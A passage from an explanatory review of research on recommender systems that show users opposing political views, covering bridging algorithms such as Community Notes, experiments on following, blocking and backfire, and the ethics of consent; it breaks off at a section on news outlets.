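Bhadani and colleagues tested four ways of ranking news sites for each person. An ordinary personalised recommender, which suggests what similar people visit, gave the least trustworthy results. Ranking sites by overall popularity or by how much the person already visited them did better. A personalised recommender that also favoured sites with diverse audiences gave the most trustworthy results, with only a small loss of accuracy in predicting people's visits. The improvement was largest for people who read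 the least trustworthy sites.

The popularity ranking predicted visits more accurately than either personalised recommender, though it gave everyone the same list. This supports a modest version of the designers' assumption, namely that popular sites can be a safer choice than the sites a user's closest political allies read. However, the ranking measured popularity across the whole public, whereas the 2017 recommender looks for popularity within one side. A site popular with everyone may be quite different from one popular only with committed conservatives.

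Rewarding audience diversity also conflicts with recommending opposing-side sources, because their audiences are by definition mainly on one side. A compromise is possible because a fairly small minority adds a lot of diversity. If 80% of a site's visitors are at 7 and 20% are at 1, the variance is 5.76, or 64% of the maximum. If only 1% are at 1, it falls to 0.36. A recommender could therefore choose conservative sources whose audiences include a substantial minority of liberals.

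### Counting approval from both sides

People may visit a site without approving of it. Liberals might read a conservative columnist just to be outraged, which would make the columnist's audience look diverse. Bridging systems are meant to avoid this by selecting content that people on both sides approve of.

Community Notes, X's system for adding context to misleading posts, is the best-known example. Volunteers write notes and rate whether other people's notes are helpful. The system doesn't ask for anyone's party. It works out which raters tend to disagree from their past ratings, using a form of matrix factorisation, and predicts each rating with this formula:

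predicted rating = μ + iᵤ + iₙ + fᵤfₙ

Here μ is the average rating, iᵤ is how generous rater u usually is, and iₙ is the general helpfulness of note n. The last term is the rater's viewpoint multiplied by the note's viewpoint, which is large when a note appeals to the rater's side. This term accounts for one-sided support, so iₙ rises only when raters with different viewpoints like the note. Under X's published rules, a note usually needs an iₙ of at least 0.40 to appear.

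For example, suppose μ is 0.5, raters are all equally generous, and their viewpoints are either +1 (left) or −1 (right). One note gets a rating of 1 from 970 people on the left and 0 from 30 people on the right. Its average rating is 0.97, but the formula fits these ratings perfectly by giving the note a viewpoint of 0.5 and a general score of 0. Another note gets an average of 0.95 from each side. Its viewpoint is then 0 and its general score is 0.45, so it would pass while the more popular note would fail. The real system also penalises large values and makes further checks, so its scores would differ somewhat.

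In June 2025, X began a pilot that applied a similar idea to ordinary posts. X showed some Community Notes contributors a label on posts liked by people who usually disagree, and invited their feedback on these posts. Likes are a weaker sign than note ratings, because contributors rate a note for its helpfulness but people can like a post for almost any reason. For example, a picture of a dog could easily get likes from both parties without helping either understand the other.

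A system for recommending opposing views would therefore need to find political posts that express a view the user doesn't hold but that people on both sides approve of. The Diverse Approval feed does part of this by selecting political and social posts that a language model expects both parties to value. In an article republished by Stuff, three of the researchers behind the 2026 X study similarly recommended content that crosses political lines while appealing to the user's own values. They warned that simply showing people the opposing side's posts could increase polarisation.

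Requiring approval from both sides can also exclude important arguments that one side strongly dislikes, such as a serious case for or against abortion. Users might then see a version of the other side that is easier to like than the real one.

### When one side's popular sources are less reliable

A recommender that treats the two sides symmetrically can create a false balance by presenting sources as equally credible when they aren't. Bhadani and colleagues found that unreliable sites clustered at both partisan extremes, but especially among sites with mostly Republican audiences. The exclusivity ranking would push our left-leaning user towards these sites. A conservative user shown the left's most exclusive sources would probably get more reliable ones on average.

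Recommending popular sites wouldn't correct the difference in reliability. Among sites with mostly Republican audiences, those with more visitors were slightly less reliable, with a correlation of −0.12, although this could be due to chance. Among sites with mostly Democratic audiences, the correlation was 0.09.

These comparisons depend on NewsGuard's judgement, which some conservatives may not accept. The scores also rate whole sites, not the accuracy of individual articles. But if the scores are roughly right, a recommender that treats both sides' most partisan sources equally would leave liberals worse informed than conservatives.

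One answer is that users need to know what the other side believes, including its mistakes. This is a good reason to show a misleading article with a warning or correction beside it, but not to recommend it as "popular and, likely, of good quality".

Another option is to apply the same minimum standard to both sides before considering popularity, much as the Add News feed did by using only outlets that two rating organisations considered reliable. To check whether rewarding audience diversity would be unfair to either side, Bhadani and colleagues counted how often it removed trustworthy sites from people's recommendations. They found no consistent difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sites. The unreliable sites it removed would probably still include more with Republican audiences than Democratic ones, so a fair standard could look biased to their readers.

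## Whether users accept recommendations from the other side

Most of the evidence suggests that many users would ignore recommendations from the opposing side. In the years before 2020, most Twitter users followed no political accounts, and those who did rarely followed any from the other side. Visible signs of popularity can make people more likely to open a story, but there is little evidence that they make an unwelcome message more convincing.

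### The survey of 93 Twitter users

Garimella and colleagues tested their 2017 recommender on the people in their election data. They sent about 6,700 private messages, saying only that they were scientists studying social media and would like help with a survey. After two weeks they had 93 valid answers, a response rate of 1.4%.

Each user saw a web form with two headlines the recommender had picked for them. The left-hand headline came from the acceptance setting, which favours articles the user is likely to endorse, and the right-hand one came from the contrarian setting. Users were asked which item they enjoyed reading more and which they disagreed with more.

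| Question | Acceptance item | Contrarian item | Both the same | Can't say |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enjoyed more | 51 | 19 | 8 | 15 |
| Disagreed with more | 22 | 57 | 7 | 7 |

These splits are too lopsided to be due to chance, and 44 of the 93 users gave both of the answers the designers expected. The acceptance item was always on the left, which is a flaw, but a habit of ticking the left-hand box can't explain both results. That habit would have favoured the acceptance item on both questions, and the item won a majority only on the first.

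The survey mostly confirms that people prefer reading what they agree with, since the acceptance setting tends to pick articles from near the user's own side. The designers wanted to find articles that people enjoy despite disagreeing with them, but they managed this for only 7 users, about one in 13. They called the results "highly encouraging". Even 7 may be an overcount, because the survey used comparisons, and a user can prefer one of two headlines while disliking both. The 1.4% who answered a stranger's message may also be unusually curious or political, and the other 98.6% might have responded differently.

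The survey didn't measure users' policy opinions or their feelings towards the other party, so it can't show whether the recommendations reduced polarisation. It also didn't record whether anyone retweeted an article, which the acceptance probability is supposed to predict.

The study also did not test whether popularity affects acceptance, because the designers never changed the weight of item popularity while keeping everything else the same. A proper test would have offered a left-leaning user two conservative articles with the same polarity score, one widely retweeted and one not.

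### Who follows political accounts

Following an account is a bigger commitment than enjoying a headline, and there is much more evidence about it. In *Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter*, Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues (2022) tracked a random sample of 1.44 million users from 2016 to 2019, and 2,624 accounts belonging to national politicians, pundits and news organisations. About 60% of the users followed none of these accounts, although the list included Donald Trump, Joe Biden, Fox News and MSNBC. By comparison, 71% followed at least one of 1,000 popular celebrities.

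A recommender that suggests a conservative commentator to someone in this 60% is offering politics to a person who hasn't shown much interest in it. It would also be hard for the recommender to place that person on either side, because it relies on political retweets.

Among liberals and conservatives who followed political accounts, about 90% of those accounts were on their own side. These users shared 13 posts from their own side for every post from the other. They added a comment to roughly a third of the posts they shared from the other side, and nearly two thirds of those comments were negative. Only 5% of the 20 million shares were of opposing-side posts without a negative comment.

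These figures come from Twitter before Elon Musk bought it. They also describe what people chose from the accounts they happened to come across, not how they would respond to a deliberate recommendation.

### Experiments on following back

Mohsen Mosleh and several co-authors created Twitter accounts that each claimed to support either the Democrats or the Republicans, had these accounts follow randomly chosen users, and counted how many followed back. The first experiment involved 842 users, according to the Social Science Research Council's summary, *Shared partisanship dramatically increases social tie formation in a Twitter field experiment*. Martel, Mosleh and colleagues (2024) report in *Blocking of counter-partisan accounts drives political assortment on Twitter* that both Democrats and Republicans were about three times as likely to follow back an account from their own party as one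 from the other.

This could be because people want to read posts they agree with, or because they want to connect with people like themselves. Mosleh, Martel and Rand (2024), in *Psychological Underpinnings of Partisan Bias in Tie Formation on Social Media*, tried to separate these motives by using some accounts that looked human and others that were openly bots. The accounts were Democratic, Republican or neutral, and each retweeted a post every day from a mainstream outlet that matched its politics. In early 2023 the accounts followed 3,013 users who had recently retweeted Fox News or MSNBC.

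Users were 18 percentage points more likely to follow back a human-looking account if it belonged to their own party than if it belonged to the other. Compared with a neutral account, they were 8 points more likely to follow back one from their own party and 10 points less likely to follow back one from the other party, so both liking and dislike contributed to the gap. When the account was an obvious bot, the gap was only 5 points. Users followed bots back less in general, but the gap was still smaller for bots after the researchers allowed for this, though the statistical support was weaker.

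The smaller gap for bots is mildly encouraging for a system that recommends articles, since reading an article doesn't require a social tie with its author. It is less encouraging for a system that recommends famous partisans, who are far from impersonal.

In a follow-up survey, the researchers asked 990 people to explain how they would respond to a new follower. Curiosity came up in 66% of the usable explanations from people who would follow back someone from the other party. Among those who would ignore such a person, 75% mentioned not wanting to see the account's posts.

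These experiments probably overstate how readily users would accept a popular source. The experimental accounts followed the user first, and some people follow back out of courtesy. A senator with three million followers is unlikely to follow users first. But the accounts were strangers with about 250 followers, and a well-known name might have attracted more interest. The experiments can't show which difference matters more.

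### Blocking

Users can also reject an account by blocking it. In Martel and colleagues' first experiment, users were 12 times as likely to block an account from the other party as one from their own. The difference was 5.7 percentage points, which implies blocking rates of roughly 6% and 0.5%. In the second experiment, users were about four times as likely to block an account from the other party as a neutral one.

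Democrats blocked Republicans more readily than Republicans blocked Democrats. The gap was smaller in a survey that showed people profiles without posts, so the Republican accounts' retweets probably contributed to it. One of the main reasons people gave for blocking was to avoid everything the account posted.

A bad recommendation can be worse than none. If a left-leaning user blocks a conservative commentator after one insulting article, the recommender can no longer show her a better article from the same source. The 2017 recommender's acceptance probability doesn't include this loss, because blocking a source and ignoring a recommendation count as the same outcome.

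*Promoting engagement with social fact-checks online* reports a survey experiment on whether people would reply to someone who corrected their post. A prior social connection with the corrector raised the stated likelihood of a reply by about 8 percentage points, while belonging to the same party made no clear difference. People also reply in order to argue, so a reply isn't evidence of acceptance. But the result suggests that users may be more receptive to an opposing source if they have already had some friendly contact with it, which a recommender could take into account.

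### Advertising a source on X

Another experiment promoted both a famous source and an obscure one, though on health rather than party politics. Kurek, Budak and colleagues (2025), in *Follow Nudges without Budges*, bought advertisements on X in February 2025 and aimed them at followers of five large accounts that had spread false health claims. Each advertisement promoted either the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, or Those Nerdy Girls, a team of women scientists who explain health research to the public. Half simply invited users to follow the account, and the other half urged them to "break the bubble and explore something new".

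| Advertisement | Views | Clicks | Click rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| CDC, plain | 6,806 | 64 | 0.94% |
| CDC, "break the bubble" | 7,305 | 114 | 1.56% |
| Those Nerdy Girls, plain | 7,075 | 59 | 0.83% |
| Those Nerdy Girls, "break the bubble" | 7,396 | 59 | 0.80% |

The 28,582 views may include some people more than once, because X doesn't report how many different users saw an advertisement. A click only opened a page with a follow button, and few people seem to have pressed it. Those Nerdy Girls gained three followers from 14,471 views, at about $164 per follower. The CDC declined to share its list of followers, so the number it gained is unknown.

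With the plain message, the CDC's lead over the little-known scientists was small enough to be due to chance. The CDC did clearly better only when the advertisement appealed to people's independence, so fame alone had little effect.

Kurek and colleagues then surveyed 400 X users who were sceptical of vaccines or mistrusted science. Many of them disliked or distrusted the CDC, and they hesitated to click on Those Nerdy Girls because they had never heard of the group.

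The experiment shows that this kind of advertising is an expensive way to diversify what people follow. It is weaker evidence that people resist opposing sources, because click rates of around 1% are normal for advertisements on X, whatever they promote. To separate indifference to the CDC from indifference to advertising, Kurek and colleagues would have needed to advertise a source these users already liked.

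### Visible popularity, expertise and position

A platform can also change how it presents an opposing article, for example by showing how many other people have recommended it. Messing and Westwood (2012), in *Selective Exposure in the Age of Social Media*, tested this by asking 739 people to choose one story from each of four lists. The researchers randomly attached the names of news organisations, including Fox News and MSNBC, to the four headlines in each list.

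When people saw only the source labels, Republicans chose Fox News stories 38% of the time and Democrats chose them 21% of the time. When they also saw how many Facebook users had supposedly recommended each story, the Republican figure fell to 25%, the rate expected from choosing randomly among four stories. Democrats' preference for MSNBC fell only from 30% to 27%, a drop that could be due to chance. When a story from the other side's outlet had over 10,000 recommendations, partisans chose it more than twice as often as they would have by chance.

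This result seems to support recommending popular items, but the stories were not really from the other side. Two of the four lists covered sport and entertainment, and the labels were unrelated to who wrote the stories. A Democrat who clicked on a "Fox News" headline may just have wanted the football results. Participants also had no reason to think that the recommendations came mainly from their political opponents, whereas a liberal would have reason to think so if a recommender showed them the article conservatives retweet most.

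The effect was much smaller in Messing and Westwood's second study, where 141 students had 15 minutes to browse 80 news stories. They opened 14.1% of the stories with a recommendation and 12.9% of those without one. These students showed no clear preference for outlets on their own side, so recommendations had little bias to reduce. *Social Media Endorsement and Selective Exposure* (Awobamise and Jarrar, 2019), a study in Nigeria, also found that likes and recommendations reduced partisan selectivity, and that they had the most influence when people chose articles from a source on the other side.

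A more recent experiment used openly political messages and got a different result. Arceneaux, Dunaway and colleagues (2025), in *Popularity or Partisanship*, showed 1,000 American adults and 803 teenagers mock tweets about school prayer, the minimum wage, police shootings and marijuana. They randomly varied whether each tweet took the participant's side, whether it cited an unknown user or an established news organisation, and how many likes and shares it had. Participants rated how accurate and convincing the argument was on a scale from 1 to 5.

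| Feature of the tweet | Change in credibility, adults | Change in credibility, teenagers |
|---|---|---|
| Opposed the participant's view | −1.12 | −1.21 |
| Cited a news organisation | 0.00 | +0.03 |
| Had many likes and shares | −0.02 | +0.05 |

The effects of the news organisation and the likes were indistinguishable from zero for both teenagers and adults. Neither feature clearly changed anyone's position on the issues. Arceneaux and colleagues also reported that opposing tweets moved people away from the position in the tweet, but their design can't really show this, because everyone saw a tweet on every issue and people who already opposed a position would have reported less support for it anyway.

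The two experiments are compatible because Messing and Westwood measured which stories people open, while Arceneaux and colleagues measured what people think of a message after reading it. A large number of shares could lead our left-leaning user to open a conservative article without making her more likely to believe it. However, Arceneaux and colleagues estimated the effect of popularity across all the tweets together, so popularity might still help or harm opposing messages in particular.

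Garimella and colleagues describe work by Q. Vera Liao and Wai-Tat Fu, who showed people each contributor's position on an issue, how extreme it was and how much expertise the contributor had. The effect depended on participants' motives. Those who wanted accurate information saw a wider range of views and agreed more with people who held moderate, mixed positions. In another of Liao's studies, people who saw opposing views side by side still tended to choose the ones that reinforced their own. Liao (2016) describes this selective exposure as a natural tendency.

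Sean Munson and Paul Resnick divide users into those who seek out diverse opinions and those who avoid being challenged. They also found that people perceive items differently depending on whether the items are highlighted or reordered. A recommender that treats everyone alike will annoy users who avoid challenge, but one that people must switch on will mainly attract those who already seek out diverse opinions and probably need it least.

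### Acceptance against challenge

The articles users accept most readily are usually the ones that challenge them least. In the 93-person survey, nearly half of the users enjoyed one article more and disagreed more with the other. A system designed only to maximise acceptance will therefore recommend the user's own side, while maximising disagreement will lead it to recommend articles that users are unlikely to read.

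Suppose, as in the earlier example, that our user has a polarity score of −0.75, with a 3% chance of accepting an article from the centre and a 0.5% chance of accepting a strongly conservative one. If an accepted article moves a reader in proportion to its distance, the expected benefit is the distance multiplied by the chance of acceptance:

| Article's position | Distance | Chance of acceptance | Expected benefit |
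|---|---|---|---|
| −0.75 (user's own) | 0 | 10% | 0 |
| 0 (centre) | 0.75 | 3% | 0.0225 |
| +0.75 (strongly conservative) | 1.5 | 0.5% | 0.0075 |

The article from the centre is three times as useful as the conservative one. Popularity would have to triple the conservative article's chance of acceptance, from 0.5% to 1.5%, to make the two equally useful. Messing and Westwood found a doubling, relative to chance, for stories from the other side's outlets, but even that wouldn't be enough.

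The numbers are invented, and the calculation assumes that people move towards what they accept. If strongly opposing articles push readers away, the case for the milder article is stronger. The calculation also leaves out what people learn from articles they would never endorse.

Retweets are also an imperfect measure of acceptance. *Motivations to connect with like-minded audiences increase partisan sharing on social media* (Marie and Petersen, 2025) found that partisans share political news partly because they expect like-minded followers to approve, and hold back when they might upset followers who disagree. A liberal with mostly liberal followers could enjoy a conservative article but not want to be seen sharing it. A recommender that learns only from retweets would count that recommendation as a failure and show her fewer articles like it. Measuring reading time, or asking users privately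 whether an article was worthwhile, might reveal more than counting retweets.

### Autonomy and consent

Some people would object to these recommendations even if they worked. Garimella and colleagues said they aimed to find an item that "nudges the user towards the opposite polarity". A platform that did this without asking would be trying to change its users' politics, when they may have come for something unrelated, such as their friends' photographs.

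The usual reply, which Pariser gave in 2011, is that every feed already selects what users see. A platform has to put posts in some order, and no order is neutral. Messing and Westwood made a similar point in 2012 and urged companies such as Facebook and Google to consider how their filtering affects society. Arceneaux and colleagues add that most platforms give users fairly little control over their feeds. Users haven't meaningfully consented to the way feeds work now either.

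This reply answers the complaint that a recommender interferes with an otherwise free choice, but not the complaint about its purpose. Users could accept that every feed has to order posts somehow and still reasonably object to one that orders them to change their political attitudes. An engagement-based feed is at least based on what the user did, even if it counts an angry reply as interest, whereas a depolarising feed is based on someone else's idea of what the user ought to read.

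Asking users' permission would answer much of the objection. Kurek and colleagues defend their advertisements on the grounds that users decide whether to add a source and can easily ignore the suggestion, which almost everyone did. Adding opposing posts directly to feeds would reach far more people, but it would remove the choice that made the advertisements easy to defend.

A platform could compromise by announcing the change, marking the added posts and letting users turn them off. It should also avoid recommending sources a user has blocked, since blocking is about as clear a refusal as a user can give. But marking posts as coming from the other side could put some readers off, which may make the recommendations less effective.

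An ethics committee at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology waived informed consent for Mosleh and colleagues' experiment, so the 3,013 users hadn't agreed to take part when the experiment's accounts followed them. Being followed by a stranger for a few days is a minor intrusion, and users could ignore or block the account. Secretly changing the political content that millions of people see before an election would be much harder to justify.

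## Field experiments with opposing politicians and commentators

Few people choose to follow the other side's leading figures, so in autumn 2017 Bail and colleagues paid Republicans and Democrats to follow a Twitter account that reposted prominent people and organisations from the opposing side. After a month, the Republicans' policy opinions were slightly more conservative, and the Democrats' had hardly changed. This is the closest test of recommending popular opposing sources, and it went badly. But nobody has established why the Republicans' opinions shifted, and other experiments have rarely found that exposure to opposing views backfires.

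### Paying people to follow the other side

A survey firm recruited Americans who called themselves Republicans or Democrats and visited Twitter at least three times a week. In mid-October, 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans gave their Twitter names and completed a ten-minute survey for $11. A week later, the researchers chose some of them at random and offered them another $11 to follow a bot, an automated account that would retweet 24 messages a day for a month. They didn't say what the messages would be about. According to the podcast Opinion Science, the bot posted only nature pictures for the first couple of days. After that, Republicans got liberal messages and Democrats got conservative ones.

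To find sources for the bots, the researchers started with 563 elected officials and presidential candidates and listed all 636,738 accounts these politicians followed. They dropped foreign accounts, US government agencies, and people and organisations outside elected office with fewer than 15 followers in this network. That left 4,176 accounts, including CNN, Fox News, Tucker Carlson and Planned Parenthood. The researchers placed each account on a left-right scale according to who followed whom, and divided the scale into seven bands. The liberal bot drew messages at random from the three most liberal bands, and the conservative bot from the three most conservative.

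These accounts are roughly equivalent to the high-degree nodes in the 2017 recommender, although they were chosen based on politicians' follows instead of ordinary users' retweets. The bots picked randomly from the accounts' posts, while the recommender favours the most retweeted ones. Politicians' most popular posts are more hostile than their posts overall, so a recommender using the same accounts could easily have shown people angrier messages. Unlike the bots, it would also have tried to estimate what each user would accept.

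Participants could earn up to $6 a week by answering questions about the bot's messages. The bot also posted a picture of an animal twice a day and deleted it just before the weekly survey, so that people who hadn't been reading couldn't look it up. 64.9% of the Democrats and 57.2% of the Republicans who got the offer accepted it. About 62% of the bots' followers could answer all the questions about the week's messages, and 50.2% could identify the animal.

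At the end of the month, participants earned $12 for retaking the first survey, which measured policy opinion by asking them to rate their agreement with ten statements from 1 to 7. Bail's *Behind the Bot Study* lists all ten, including "Business corporations make too much profit" and "Government is almost always wasteful and inefficient". The others covered subjects such as immigration, welfare, racial discrimination and military strength. Higher scores meant more conservative opinions.

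### A small shift among Republicans

Bail and colleagues analysed 697 Democrats and 542 Republicans, including a comparison group that never got the offer. The table shows the estimated change in opinion and the number of people each estimate applies to.

| Group | Republicans | Democrats |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who got the offer | +0.12 (316 people) | −0.02 (416) |
| Followed the bot all month | +0.19 (181) | −0.04 (271) |
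| Answered some questions correctly | +0.31 (121) | −0.05 (211) |
| Answered every question correctly | +0.60 (53) | −0.14 (66) |

The first row is the intention-to-treat effect. A change of 0.12 points, averaged over ten statements, is roughly equivalent to each Republican changing one answer by slightly more than one step. It equals 0.11 standard deviations. If the bot had no effect, a difference this large would occur about 8 times in 1,000. None of the changes among Democrats was statistically significant.

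The estimates further down the table are larger mostly because they divide the same total effect among fewer people. An average of 0.12 points across 316 Republicans is about 38 points in total. If the offer could affect only people who complied, that total works out to 0.21 points each for the 181 who followed the bot, 0.31 for the 121 who answered some questions, and 0.72 for the 53 who answered all of them. The published estimates are similar, though they also adjust for other differences between people.

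The figure of 0.60 is therefore much less impressive than it looks. It is based on the assumption that the whole effect came from 53 people and that the bot had no effect on the 121 who answered only some of the questions. The estimates would rise from row to row in much the same way if all 181 followers had changed by the same amount, so the rise does not show that closer reading causes more backfire, although Opinion Science's host described the result that way.

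The contrast between the parties is also less certain than the separate results suggest. Republicans moved 0.12 points away from the bot's side and Democrats moved 0.02. The standard error of this 0.10-point gap is about 0.05, by a rough calculation from the published figures, so chance could just about explain it. But the researchers had predicted before the experiment that conservatives would be more prone to backfire, rather than only noticing the pattern afterwards.

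The Democrats' result is the relevant one for the left-leaning user in the earlier examples. The plausible range for the effect is from about 0.07 points in the liberal direction to 0.03 points in the conservative direction, so a month of exposure to prominent conservatives probably made little difference to Democrats' policy opinions.

The experiment provides less evidence about the other two kinds of polarisation. The survey included questions about other political attitudes, but Bail and colleagues did not report in the paper whether people came to like the other party more or less. A purely structural measure would have shown progress, because 181 Republicans had gained a link to an account that spread liberal messages.

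### Why did the Republicans move?

Bail and colleagues couldn't identify the cause, which they considered perhaps the study's most important limitation. Their additional analyses suggested it was unlikely that people changed their answers because they knew researchers were studying them, or that the liberal bot was more extreme than the conservative one. They couldn't rule out several other explanations, which have quite different implications for a recommender.

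The bot may have made people think more like partisans just by adding 24 political messages a day to their feeds, whoever wrote them. If so, a recommender would do the same harm with obscure sources as with famous ones, but it might avoid the harm by replacing political posts instead of adding to them. Bail and colleagues could have tested this with a bot that retweeted people's own side, but they didn't include one.

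Other evidence suggests that a feed can change policy opinions within weeks. In *The political effects of X’s feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned American users to an algorithmic or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one moved users' opinions in a conservative direction. But the experiment changed the whole feed, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of seeing more politics.

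Republicans may also have reacted to who was speaking. The liberal bot retweeted women and members of ethnic minorities, and seeing more of them may have pushed some Republicans to the right regardless of what they wrote. If so, a recommender could recommend liberal arguments from people whom conservatives already identify with, but it would then be hiding other liberals because of who they are.

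Resentment of elites is the explanation most relevant to popular sources. The bots showed only high-profile figures, and Bail and colleagues suggested that a bias against elites could have made the backfire worse. If Republicans dislike famous liberals because they are famous, a popular moderate would also do badly, and a recommender system should suggest ordinary people instead.

But elites are also more polarised than the public, and Republicans may have disliked how left-wing the messages were. If so, they would object to an obscure radical but not to a popular moderate. This explanation matches the repulsion models, and would be a reason not to prioritise articles that circulate almost entirely on one side, as the recommender does. It would not be a reason to avoid popular sources.

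*What Contributes to Affective Polarization in Networked Online Environments?* (2025) cites an argument by Banda and Cluverius that extreme leaders in the other party increase affective polarisation more than equally extreme leaders in one's own, particularly among people interested in politics. The review also cites Wagner and Harteveld's suggestion that leaders can reduce hostility by signalling that they are willing to work with other parties in a coalition. Recommending prominent people may therefore help if the recommender picks posts that show them cooperating with other parties, though these are probably not the ones shared most.

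Testing these explanations would take at least two more bots, one retweeting moderate elites and one retweeting ordinary partisans. Bail's lab later ran an experiment with ordinary people, pairing each participant with a member of the other party to discuss immigration or gun control on a chat app the lab had built. Bail told Opinion Science that people who used the app became a lot less polarised than people who didn't, and that the change was about twice as large among Republicans. But the conversations were private, anonymous and two-way, and any of these features could explain the better result. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that non-elites make better messengers.

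### What participants told interviewers

Bail's team searched the bots' messages for a pattern that would explain the result and found none. The researchers then ran a second experiment, again paying people to follow a bot that retweeted politicians, journalists and media organisations from the other side. This time they also held about 154 interviews to get to know the participants. Bail drew on these interviews for his 2021 book *Breaking the Social Media Prism*.

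One participant, whom Bail calls Patty, seemed likely to be persuaded. She usually voted Democrat when she voted at all, but she disliked both parties, worried about immigration and thought the government taxed and regulated too much. The bot showed her posts by centre-right writers such as David Brooks as well as combative politicians such as Ted Cruz. Patty noticed the combative ones, came to feel she had to choose a side, and chose the Democrats.

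Bail concludes that most people experience opposing views on social media as an attack on their identity. He told Duke Today (2021) that seeing such views usually doesn't make people reflect or become more moderate. This reaction differs somewhat from motivated reasoning, because Patty doesn't seem to have engaged with the conservatives' arguments at all, even though she agreed with some of them.

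If Bail is right, a mixed selection of popular sources can be more partisan in practice than its average score suggests. A designer might balance one source like Cruz with several like Brooks to make the feed moderate on average, but a reader who pays attention mainly to Cruz will have a much more partisan experience. The most exclusive sources may also be the most clearly partisan, so that a reader can tell which side they are on before reading their arguments.

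The interviews suggest this explanation but don't prove it. Patty is one person, and Democrats in the first experiment didn't clearly move in the direction she did. Bail says her reaction was exactly what the experiment had found, but the experiment found it only among Republicans. A single case can also be misleading. Another participant's attitudes towards African Americans became much more positive within a few months, and Bail searched the survey data for a possible cause in the bot's messages, but it turned out that the man had started a relationship with an African American woman.

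The lab's next bots still focused on prominent people, but the lab chose those people differently. In an interview with Hendrix (2021), in *Breaking the Social Media Prism*, Bail described a leaderboard that ranks politicians, journalists and advocacy groups by how well both sides receive their tweets. One bot retweets conservatives who appeal to liberals, and another retweets liberals who appeal to conservatives. The Civic Tech Field Guide (2022) adds that each bot posts 12 messages a day and that the lab screens out uncivil ones.

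These bots are a form of bridging, and they would have shown Patty more of Brooks and less of Cruz. Bail described the tools as nudges towards greater self-awareness and didn't claim that they would transform anything. People have to choose to follow the bots, so the bots will probably reach those who are already curious about the other side.

### How rare is backfire?

Bail and colleagues' result stands out because researchers who look for backfire usually don't find it. The strongest evidence comes from *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?* (Guess and Coppock, 2018). It reports three large survey experiments, two with workers on the website Mechanical Turk and one with a nationally representative sample. They found no evidence of backlash, even in conditions where it should be likely in theory. People's views moved towards the information they saw, including when it contradicted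 those views. *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)* corrects eight mistakes in the published article, but none affects this finding.

An average can include a minority whose views shift in the opposite direction, so Guess and Coppock also examined the results by how extreme people's attitudes were, how important they considered the issue, and their party and ideology. They concluded that backlash is "much rarer than commonly supposed".

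Researchers in this field disagree partly because they measure backfire differently. Partisans often dismiss an opposing argument as weak, but this doesn't show that the argument hardened their views, because a person can find an argument unconvincing and still move slightly towards it. To detect backfire, researchers need a randomly chosen group who didn't see the argument, to show what people would have believed without it. Bail and colleagues had such a group, so this objection doesn't apply to their study.

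The two sets of results can both be right. Guess and Coppock gave people information in a survey, where they had no audience and little reason to defend their political side, whereas participants in the experiment by Bail and colleagues saw messages from well-known partisans for a month on a platform where others could watch them respond. Bail told Opinion Science that some participants in the bot research ganged up on the bot and encouraged one another. A recommender for popular sources would put people in a situation much more like Bail's experiment than Guess and Coppock's.

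Still, the evidence that prominent opponents cause backfire is one modest effect, found in one party during one month of Donald Trump's first year as president. Bail and colleagues studied only frequent Twitter users who identified with a party, and warned that independents and occasional users might react differently. They also said it was unclear how people in other countries would respond. Where several parties have to govern together, voters might see an opposing politician as a possible partner.

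Without the payments, many participants would probably have ignored the bot, as most people ignored the advertisements that Kurek and colleagues bought. The effect of a real recommender, good or bad, would therefore tend to be smaller than the bot's. The people who read its suggestions would also have chosen to do so, and may be less likely to feel attacked.

### Hiding politicians instead of adding them

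If prominent politicians drive people apart, hiding their posts might reduce polarisation. Jaidka, Lelkes and colleagues (2026) tested this on X around the 2024 US election in *The Elite Effect*. Participants installed Twilly, an app that displayed their X feed and could hide posts. It hid posts by political elites for one group, and posts by or mentioning them for another. A control group saw the feed unaltered. The app hid elites from both parties, so the experiment wasn't the exact reverse of the bot study, which added elites from one side only.

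*Supplementary Materials for The Elite Effect* reports results for the 648 people who completed the final survey after 28 days with the app. The estimates below are in standard deviations, and the estimate for the gap in warmth between the parties includes a range of plausible values.

| Outcome | Hid posts by elites | Also hid posts mentioning them |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer gap between the parties | +0.14 (−0.05 to +0.34) | +0.10 (−0.09 to +0.30) |
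| Social distance from the other party | +0.01 | −0.02 |
| Belief in political rumours | −0.42 | −0.42 |
| Knowledge of international news | +0.48 | +0.32 |

Hiding elites made no detectable difference to people's feelings about the other party or to how far they saw it as a threat to the nation. Yet strongly partisan content fell by about 14 percentage points as a share of what people viewed, and by about 20 points as a share of what they retweeted.

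This is some evidence against the idea that partisans stay hostile because they see famous politicians, at least over four weeks. But Jaidka and colleagues had far too few participants to detect a benefit as small as the one Stray and colleagues found with their alternative feeds. They also ran the experiment around a presidential election, when people could hardly avoid politicians elsewhere.

The result also does not contradict Bail and colleagues, who measured policy opinions. Hiding both sides' politicians at once could also have effects that cancel out.

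In the unaltered feeds on X, about 64% of the partisan content that Democrats saw came from the other side, whereas about 64% of what Republicans saw came from their own. A recommender designed for users in filter bubbles would therefore have been unsuited to many Democrats on X.

The improvements in knowledge and resistance to rumours look large, but the study's design makes them hard to trust. Jaidka and colleagues recruited the control group in an earlier phase than the two groups whose feeds they altered, so the groups answered questions about current events at different times. One question concerned the COP29 climate summit, which took place in November 2024, and people who joined later were more likely to have heard about it. If the improvements are real, a system that favours popular politicians could leave people worse informed even if it had no effect on their feelings.

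The groups also differed before the app hid any posts. On international news, the control group averaged 8.6 in the first survey, compared with 10.3 and 9.8 for the other two groups. Jaidka and colleagues measured changes from that first survey, adjusted for age, education and politics, and ran separate checks on recruitment timing. But everyone in the control group joined in one phase and everyone else in another, so no adjustment can fully separate the effect of hiding politicians from the effect of joining later. Nearly half the participants in each group also dropped out before the final survey. A new trial that recruited all three groups at once would resolve much of the doubt, and it could add a fourth group for which the app hid only the other side's politicians.

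## Field experiments with opposing news outlets

Experiments with opposing news outlets have had better results than the one with opposing politicians and commentators. In the largest, people who were offered outlets from the other side became slightly less hostile to the other party, but their political opinions did not change. Three smaller experiments, including one that sent people to some of the most partisan sites in the United States, found little or no backfire. But the experiments differ in so many ways that it is impossible to tell how much of the difference in results is due to the outlets themselves.

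### Offering outlets on Facebook

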